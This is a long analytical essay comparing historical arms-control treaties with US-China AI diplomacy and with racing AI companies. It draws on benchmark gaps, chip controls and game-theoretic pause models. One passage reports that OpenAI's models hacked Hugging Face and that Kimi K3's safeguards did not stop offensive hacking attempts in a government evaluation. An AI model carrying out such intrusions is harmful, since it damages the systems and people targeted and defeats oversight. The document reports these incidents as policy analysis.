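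By the early 1960s the Soviet Union had only about a fifth as many long-range missiles and bombers as the United States, according to figures in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* (Bonin, 2016). In August 1963 the two countries and Britain nevertheless signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because the parties could not agree on inspections. The treaty is still in force, but it did not require anyone to give up weapons, and the United States has carried out more nuclear tests since signing it than before. The treaty barely affected the gap between the arsenals, so that gap was a small obstacle to agreement.

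The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while all other members promise not to acquire them. Nearly every country has joined, in many cases for the peaceful technology and protection described earlier. But most of those countries were not competing with the superpowers, and many were their allies. Countries that feared a nuclear neighbor were harder to persuade. India stayed out after China got the bomb, and Pakistan stayed out because India did. The treaty is therefore weak evidence of what a follower in a close rivalry would accept.

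China has so far refused to negotiate nuclear limits with the United States and Russia. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 for each of the other two. Beijing has consistently cited this gap when rejecting three-way talks on reductions, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On November 19, 2026, the three presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and proposed no limits. China usually demands that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping did not repeat this demand in his statement before the meeting.

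That morning President Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether the United States would cut 2,000 of its own. If his account is accurate, China was not asking for parity, because the United States would still have about five times as many warheads as China after such a cut. Taiwan is another obstacle. Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because the United States was sending arms to Taiwan.

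### Near equals who failed

The superpowers were roughly level overall when they failed to limit MIRVs in SALT, but the United States was ahead in MIRVs and wanted to keep testing them. By 1993 both countries had deployed thousands of MIRV warheads, and they signed START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Russia's parliament approved the treaty on condition that the United States stay in the ABM Treaty. When the United States left in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II the next day. Parity in MIRVs had helped make the ban acceptable, but a dispute about missile defense kept it from ever taking effect.

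New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting its main limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement. Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China.

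*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months. After the six months had passed, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not talking and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*How the American "Best" Became the Enemy of the Good*, 2026). In December 2026 the Arms Control Association found that negotiations had still not begun.

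American and Russian strategic forces had remained close to equal, so a loss of parity does not explain the lapse. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already wrecked the inspections and most other contact. The United States also had to consider China, because a limit that keeps American forces level with Russia's could leave them behind Russia's and China's combined if China keeps expanding its arsenal.

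Intermediate-range missiles had already caused similar trouble. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Eric Edelman, a former American defense official writing for the think tank CSBA in 2021, recounts that Russia's defense minister complained in 2007 that he needed such missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China, which the treaty didn't bind. Russia then secretly developed one, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Even when an agreement treats two rivals equally, they can lose interest in it if a third country is gaining on them.

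India and Pakistan have had similar numbers of warheads since their nuclear tests in 1998. They have agreed on measures to reduce the risk of accidental war, but not on limits to their arsenals, which both have continued to expand.

| Case | Balance of forces | What the terms required | Could rivals check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan behind the United States and Britain | scrap ships and keep to ratios | yes, battleships are hard to hide | signed; Japan left in 1936 |
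| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | put bomb material under international control | only with inspectors inside each country | no agreement |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Soviet Union far behind | test only underground | yes, from outside | signed and still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | five nuclear states and many without weapons | acquire no new arsenals | partly, by inspecting civilian sites | signed, with a few holdouts |
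| Nuclear limits on China, to 2026 | China at about an eighth of the American total | stop or slow its build-up | only with much more openness | refused |
| Ban on MIRVs, 1969 to 2002 | level overall, with the United States ahead in MIRVs at first | one warhead per missile | not by satellite alone | no ban took effect |
| Successor to New START, 2026 | level | keep equal limits | yes, if inspections resumed | no agreement |

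In these cases, unequal rivals sometimes reached agreement and sometimes did not. Both attempts between evenly matched rivals failed, although SALT shows that such rivals can succeed. Ease of verification distinguishes the successes from the failures somewhat better than the balance of forces does, which fits Coe and Vaynman's view that the risks of inspection are the main reason arms control is rare. The exception is New START, which the United States and Russia had verified successfully for years before they let it lapse.

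### Nuclear rivals since 1949

Seven cases chosen for their fame are a poor sample. Bonin compared all five pairs of nuclear-armed strategic rivals from 1949 to 2010, dividing each relationship into periods by who led the two countries, for a total of 37 periods.

Bonin scored each period from 0 to 1 on several conditions. The nuclear balance score is the size of the smaller arsenal divided by the size of the larger, so 1 means parity. For arms control, 0.2 means symbolic gestures, 0.4 means measures such as crisis hotlines, 0.6 means some restraint or openness about weapons, 0.8 means limits on weapons, and 1 means reductions. The next table divides these scores at the midpoint.

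| Nuclear balance | Periods | Periods with arms control (0.6 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller arsenal at least about half the larger | 15 | 14 |
| Smaller arsenal less than about half the larger | 22 | 2 |

The two exceptions among the unequal rivals were Nikita Khrushchev's nuclear test moratorium with President Eisenhower, which collapsed, and his 1963 agreements with President Kennedy, which included the test ban. Bonin concludes that parity is "often necessary, though not sufficient", and that unequal rivals can usually agree only on modest measures.

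A formal test gives a slightly weaker result. For parity to be strictly necessary, the balance score in each period should be at least as high as the arms control score. The balance scores cover 11.4 of the 13.8 total for arms control, or 83 percent, which is below the usual standard of 90 percent. The reverse claim, that rivals fail to make arms control commitments only when their arsenals are unequal, passes at 91 percent.

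The striking contrast in the table rests on very few relationships. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia account for 11 of the 14 near-equal periods with arms control, and Bonin gives leaders partial credit for keeping their predecessors' treaties. China is a rival in 18 of the 22 unequal periods. The comparison is therefore largely between one relationship that developed a habit of arms control and several in which China had little interest in it. Some of China's rivalries were also calm enough that neither side may have seen much need for a treaty. Following one pair over time would be a fairer comparison. The American and Soviet scores do rise after 1969, but that is mostly the same evidence as SALT.

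Parity also explains little about how much arms control rivals achieve. The balance between Washington and Moscow scores 0.8 in every period from 1974 to 2001, while the arms control score varies between 0.6 and 1. The two countries only observed older agreements under Ronald Reagan and Leonid Brezhnev, but they signed the INF Treaty under Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

Bonin attributes the most ambitious agreements partly to the parties' similar ideas about what nuclear weapons are for, including whether to use them first. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise to power fits both explanations.

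LaMar (2017), in *The Importance of Power Balance in Nuclear Arms Negotiations*, examines an older dispute over whether bargaining succeeds more often between equals or unequals. LaMar compares the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was far ahead, with the INF Treaty, and argues that a revised version of the theory favoring unequal rivals better explains both. Because both episodes ended in a settlement, they can show how rivals reach agreement under different balances of power, but not whether bargaining is more likely to fail between equals or unequals.

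### When the stronger side gives something up

If parity helps mainly because nobody wants to lock in a disadvantage, agreements between unequal rivals should require the stronger party to give up some of its advantage. In a chapter with Jordan Becker, Lippert examined 29 agreements on conventional forces in Europe between 1919 and 2015 and found that the stronger party accepted a relative loss in only seven. The other 22 preserved the existing balance, however one-sided, and none of the 29 made the stronger party the weaker one.

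Lippert and Becker expected three conditions to matter: a peaceful wider order, a balance that the stronger party considered dangerously unstable, and trouble paying to stay ahead. The stronger party gave ground in all four agreements where all three were present. A shortage of resources made the largest difference. The stronger party gave ground in five of the nine agreements made when it was short of resources, and in two of the other 20. It accepted parity in three cases: Britain at Washington, the Soviet Union in the INF Treaty, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

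This sample excludes failed negotiations, so it cannot show whether equally matched parties sign agreements more often than unequal ones. It does show that parties can sign despite an unequal balance, since most of the agreements wrote one into their terms. However, many of them followed a war, when the loser had little choice. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, quotes the scholar Fred Tanner's view that after a one-sided war "the chances for lasting arms agreements are almost nil", though Lippert suspects that Tanner relied on too few cases.

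Lippert's own study of 22 such agreements is also discouraging for rivals of similar rank. Agreements that limited the total forces of competing great powers tended to fail, as did agreements between great powers that gave no role to an international body. Great powers have more ways to shift their competition into areas an agreement doesn't cover. Equal limits may also let one side gather enough forces in one place to attack.

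The number of powers also matters. In *Arms Control Failure and the Balance of Power* (2000), Schofield argues that arms control depends on states being able to predict each other's behavior, whereas a balance of power deters aggressors partly because they cannot be sure who will come to the victim's aid. Arms control therefore becomes more important as the world approaches a two-power contest. Among several powers, a successful agreement can sometimes make war more likely by weakening the fear that outsiders will intervene. The United States and the Soviet Union were close to the two-power case in 1972, but by 2026 China is a third power, which may be another reason parity between Washington and Moscow no longer produces treaties.

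### Treaties that ask little

States choose which treaties to sign, and they may choose those that require only what they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare such states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy music. They define a treaty's depth as the extent to which it changes its members' behavior, and argue that most treaties are shallow.

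They use an example to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries both start with tariffs of 100 percent. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. For a cut of 5 percent, each country can deter the other by threatening to abandon the treaty for two periods. A cut of 37 percent requires a threat to abandon it forever, and no threat of this kind can support a larger cut.

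Several nuclear agreements look shallow by this standard. The parties to the 1963 test ban moved their tests underground. Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had never planned to build a bomb. In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, with or without a treaty. Six months later he and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty that set the same range. Bonin gives that period the highest possible score for arms control.

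Even the deeper agreements are hard to judge. Britain and the Soviet Union were short of money when they accepted parity, and might have made some of the same cuts without an agreement. Gorbachev announced large unilateral reductions in Europe before signing the treaty on conventional forces. Mixed motives, as in SALT, add to the difficulty. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together in the ABM Treaty, and a state that signs for advantage may give up only what it didn't want.

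Counting treaties therefore probably exaggerates what parity can do. Evenly matched rivals can easily agree to freeze forces that neither planned to expand, and researchers will count the treaty as a success. Two countries racing to build advanced AI would give up much more in a joint pause, because each would be stopping work it badly wanted to continue. The Washington Naval Treaty is a closer precedent than the test ban, because it stopped work on battleships that governments had already begun building. Its members could see each other's shipyards, and the strongest of them could no longer easily afford to stay ahead.

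## The United States and China, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither country has promised the other that it will limit how capable its AI becomes. If a closer race makes rivals more willing to accept limits, the two countries' interest in such agreements should have grown as the gap in their AI capabilities narrowed.

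### The gap in capability

On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. By the results in DeepSeek's own report, the model was only about two months behind.

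| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's report left out the last three tests. The first two are public, so developers can tune their models for them, and leading models now score so high on them that they are hard to tell apart. PortBench and this version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public. CAISI also committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

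A gap stated in percent, such as the 2.7 percent from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, therefore means little unless one knows which tests it is based on. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), found a gap of 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

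A lag measured in months is easier to interpret, but it also depends on the method. Companies release models at intervals, and a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can match the Chinese model to the American model scoring just above it or just below it, or fit smooth trends to both countries' scores. Matching it to the stronger model makes the lag look shorter, because that model usually came out later.

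Even so, several measures suggest that the gap narrowed in 2026. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, a group in which Chinese developers are prominent, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In May, however, CAISI still put the usual Chinese lag at roughly eight months.

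The gap is wider in hacking, one of the abilities that worry governments most. In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

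### The gap in computing power

The two countries are much further apart in chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy to do the same work.

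One pair of sites cannot establish the national ratio, although the result is of the same order as the tenfold American advantage cited earlier. Counting data centers inside China also misses chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and some chips enter China illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia, equivalent to nearly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s at 2025 prices.

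Whether this amounts to parity depends on which resource will decide the race. If a few months' difference between models is easy to make up, neither country can count on winning. If AI comes to do most AI research, and does it faster on more chips, the United States has good reason to expect to win. An American official who trusts the chip figures and a Chinese official who trusts the benchmark scores could both be optimistic about a race. In Fearon's account, rivals fail to find a bargain when both are optimistic in this way.

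### What the governments agreed

| Meeting | What both governments accepted | What remained open, or only one side said |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | talks between officials on AI | what the talks should produce |
| Geneva, May 2024 | no announced agreement | how to reduce the risks each side raised |
| Lima, November 2024 | human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | any way to check |
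| Beijing, May 2026 | a government dialogue on AI | its agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | use of that dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | which incidents count, and what notice to give |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | an action plan for relations in general | AI guardrails, and human involvement in military decisions |

The first three meetings took place under President Joe Biden. In California, he and Xi Jinping were repairing relations that had broken down over Taiwan, and China complained that American export controls "seriously hurt" its interests, according to Axios' *Biden and China's Xi agree to resume military-to-military communications* (2023). The nuclear pledge came at their meeting a year later, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The pledge covers one use of AI and does not limit how capable the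 technology may become.

DeepSeek released R1 two months after that pledge. R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by four months, as short a lag as any in Epoch AI's series. But many Americans called for a faster race in 2025, and the Trump administration held no official AI dialogue with China until 2026. This suggests that closeness in capability alone does not make governments want an agreement.

The United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. The visit had seemed at first to change little. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that Trump and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither government's summary of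 the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Trump took a very different position in public, telling the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China did too. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement beside Trump hours later that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

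After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI is Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments confirmed that they would create the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it.

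Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and to prevent the misuse of AI together, and that the two countries should draw on their strengths "rather than guard against each other". He also said relations should rest on "fairness", which includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". That phrase resembles the "equal security" that Soviet diplomats wanted before SALT. It would rule out the lasting American lead in AI that Anthropic and others recommend, but it doesn't commit China to slowing down.

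The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 is the hardest to assess, because the accounts differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic rules for AI safety. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes only an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It reports that Xi called for human control of AI, but not that Trump agreed to it.

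The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, also quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

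Bessent's remark about competition fits all the results so far. The two governments have discussed how to use AI and how to warn each other when something goes wrong, but they have not agreed to build anything more slowly. At the same Shenzhen gathering, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

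### Why the talks opened in 2026

The narrower gap in AI capability may be one reason the two governments planned AI talks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and analysts thought it could bring China closer to the United States within weeks, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). News of the planned talks broke five days after the release. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators argued Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

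That explanation is flattering to China, and the dates only partly support it. The governments agreed to a dialogue in May, before Kimi K3 was publicly released. They also held talks in 2024, before R1's release, and those talks stopped in 2025, just after R1 came out.

Fear of the technology explains the content of the talks better. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risk. That summer, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on American models had blocked his team from using them for defense, so the team turned to an open Chinese model. The day before the summit, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared rules. An incident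 channel addresses this kind of worry but would be of little use to a government concerned only about losing its lead.

The gap may still have mattered, but in a different way from the footrace. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking, yet it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. Once Chinese models could cause a serious incident, Washington had reason to want a channel to Beijing, even if those models never caught up with American ones. In the race models described earlier, this is a rise in the shared danger, not in China's chance of winning.

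That danger is probably not the whole explanation. Two weeks before the summit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the leaders to discuss slowing down. Both instead rebuffed calls from the American technology industry for slower development, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026).

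Trade explains much of the timing. Bessent and He were negotiating about tariffs, farm purchases and rare-earth minerals, and they added AI to those talks. In September they extended a trade truce by only two months, which put off the dispute over technology restrictions and gave the presidents a reason to meet again soon, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). But the countries' 2025 trade deal did not lead to an AI dialogue.

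The effect of the presidents' preferences is hard to separate from that of other factors. Shenzhen was their third summit of the year, and Trump has taken a personal interest in AI, including what the government calls it. The change of US president in January 2025 also fits the interruption in the talks better than any measure of the capability gap does. If the opening depends on two presidents who like meeting each other, it may not last after they leave office.

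There are too few episodes to isolate the effect of the capability gap. Concern about AI accidents probably shaped what the two sides discussed, while trade and personal diplomacy gave them occasions to discuss it. Closer competition may have made American officials take Chinese AI more seriously, but it did not make either government offer to stop. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He recommends that each country improve its own safety practices and tell the other enough about them that neither assumes its rival is ignoring the danger.

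### Slowing China down

While the two governments talked about AI safety, the United States was trying to widen the gap in AI capability. Its chip controls limit what Chinese companies can do with their own research, and its action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) limits what they can copy.

American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met, requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses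 this access completely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Ahmed puts the possible lag at up to nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

The dispute over distillation grew while the diplomacy continued. Before the May summit, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Two weeks before Xi came to Washington, three American security agencies made a similar charge against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to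 Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A simplified version of Gan's model shows why that disagreement matters for parity. Suppose the follower is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from copying, while the leader advances at a steady pace.

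| Effect of American policy | Follower's catch-up time if the leader stops now | Leader's eventual lead if both keep racing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 months | 6 months |
| follower's own research slows by half | 16.5 months | 6.8 months |
| follower copies half as fast | 16.5 months | 12 months |

If both countries keep racing, slowing the follower's copying doubles the lead, while slowing its own research barely changes it. Under Gan's assumptions, halving the speed of the follower's research would also require taking away three-quarters of its chips. This comparison overstates the difference between the two approaches, because a company also needs chips to train on what it copies. If copying supplies much less than 80 percent of Chinese progress, chip controls matter more.

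Either policy would give the United States longer to respond if China broke an agreement to pause, which should make a pause easier to keep. But it would also make a pause less attractive to China, which would be agreeing to stay further behind.

The United States might instead offer to loosen the controls in exchange for safety measures. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the issue was still unresolved in November. In SALT, Moscow similarly accepted a freeze on launchers partly to limit American missile defense. Sheehan opposes such a bargain because he thinks a government that takes safety measures only as a concession will take them half-heartedly. He argues that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want only looser controls from the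 dialogue.

A trade would also be hard to reverse, because either government could abandon its safety promise at any time and China could keep the chips it had already received. Delivering the chips gradually, or only to sites that American inspectors could visit, would reduce the problem. Trump may also lose the option of trading chips. As of December 3, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun, and a president cannot easily bargain away restrictions written into law.

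Beijing resents the same controls and treats them as a reason to become self-reliant. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay in a Chinese state magazine, describes a cycle in which American restrictions push China to develop its own technology, and Washington then sees Chinese advances as a reason for more restrictions. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia. If Huawei eventually can, the controls will have delayed parity but helped create a rival that the United States can no longer slow down. Washington would then be unable to win China's restraint by offering to lift them.

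## Near-tied companies

The US government can require all the leading American AI companies to slow down, but no authority could require the same of both Washington and Beijing. There are also more than two leading companies, and they have to answer to investors and courts. Each of these differences changes the effect of near parity.

### More companies, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety slows the firm down but makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. As more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same.

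In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the danger has grown so much that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms keep racing. According to Dziuda in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

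Each firm can rationally keep racing even when all would be better off stopping. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. The winner's expected payoff is then −20, and each loser's is −60. Three evenly matched firms each have a one-in-three chance of winning, so each expects about −47. A firm that drops out expects −60 if the other two continue and the danger stays the same, so it keeps racing. If all three stopped, each would get zero.

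In this model, limiting computing power can make AGI less safe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. The researchers therefore see merit in limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for a similar problem. Evenly matched companies each choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

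| Arrangement | Length of the race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies under a common speed rule | 69 | 6% |

Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's figures for three racing companies, so only the comparisons between rows are results. Most of the danger comes from competition for the commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. If arriving early mattered half as much, the chance of catastrophe with three companies would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

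The effect of adding companies is less certain than the table suggests. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless.

Gan also finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule without being told to. They would stay exactly level whatever any of them did. Parity is dangerous in the other cases because any company can pull ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

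### One holdout

A pause has to include every company that could take the lead before it ends. A company far ahead of the rest can therefore pause alone, but one of five near-tied companies needs the other four to pause too. If each company has a 90 percent chance of complying, independently of the others, a pause has an 81 percent chance of holding between two companies and a 59 percent chance among five.

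One company's refusal can also change what the others want to do. Suppose five equally capable companies each have a business worth 100, and whoever reaches AGI first wins a further 100. If all of them pause until AGI is safe to build, each later has a one-in-five chance of the prize, so the pause is worth 120 to each. If one company races, there is a 45 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything, and each additional racer adds five percentage points. All racers are equally likely to win.

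| Companies already racing | Payoff to another company if it stays paused | Payoff if it joins the race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 110 |
| 1 | 55 | 75 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 45 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 42 |

While everyone is paused, a company that accepts these numbers has no reason to move first. But a company that puts the danger of racing alone at 35 percent instead of 45 expects 130 from racing, more than the 120 it gets from the pause, so it starts. The second company now does better by joining, and so do the third, fourth and fifth. They all end up with 42 instead of 120, although four of them would have kept the pause. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk-taking can be an equilibrium.

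The example depends on the companies being close in capability. If the holdout were years behind, the other four could pause without it for a while, since it would be unlikely to win before the pause ended.

A company might instead slow down first and hope that others follow. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. The commitment has to be credible because competitors would otherwise expect the firm to abandon it under pressure.

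Gan finds that when one of several evenly matched companies slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large enough compared with what each company is worth without it. With two companies, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times as much as a company is without it, with four more than eight times, and with five more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller than that, the rivals speed up. In Gan's main example, a larger slowdown by one of three companies does slow the other two, but only part of the way. Slowing down to set an example is therefore more promising when there are two companies than when there are many.

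### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. The company committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This promise is meant for a company that has fallen behind, and it would be hard to apply to a near tie. Several companies might each have a fair chance of success within two years without any of them having a better-than-even chance of being first. OpenAI would also have to judge that a competitor shared its values and took safety seriously enough.

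Anthropic's promises have moved in the other direction. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. A revision in February 2026 replaced that commitment with a promise to delay development if Anthropic judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

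A few months later, Anthropic described a second case in which it expected to slow down or pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes its statement that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The two statements cover the cases where Anthropic has a clear lead and where the leading developers pause together, but not the case where Anthropic is level with rivals that keep going, which is where the incentive to race is strongest.

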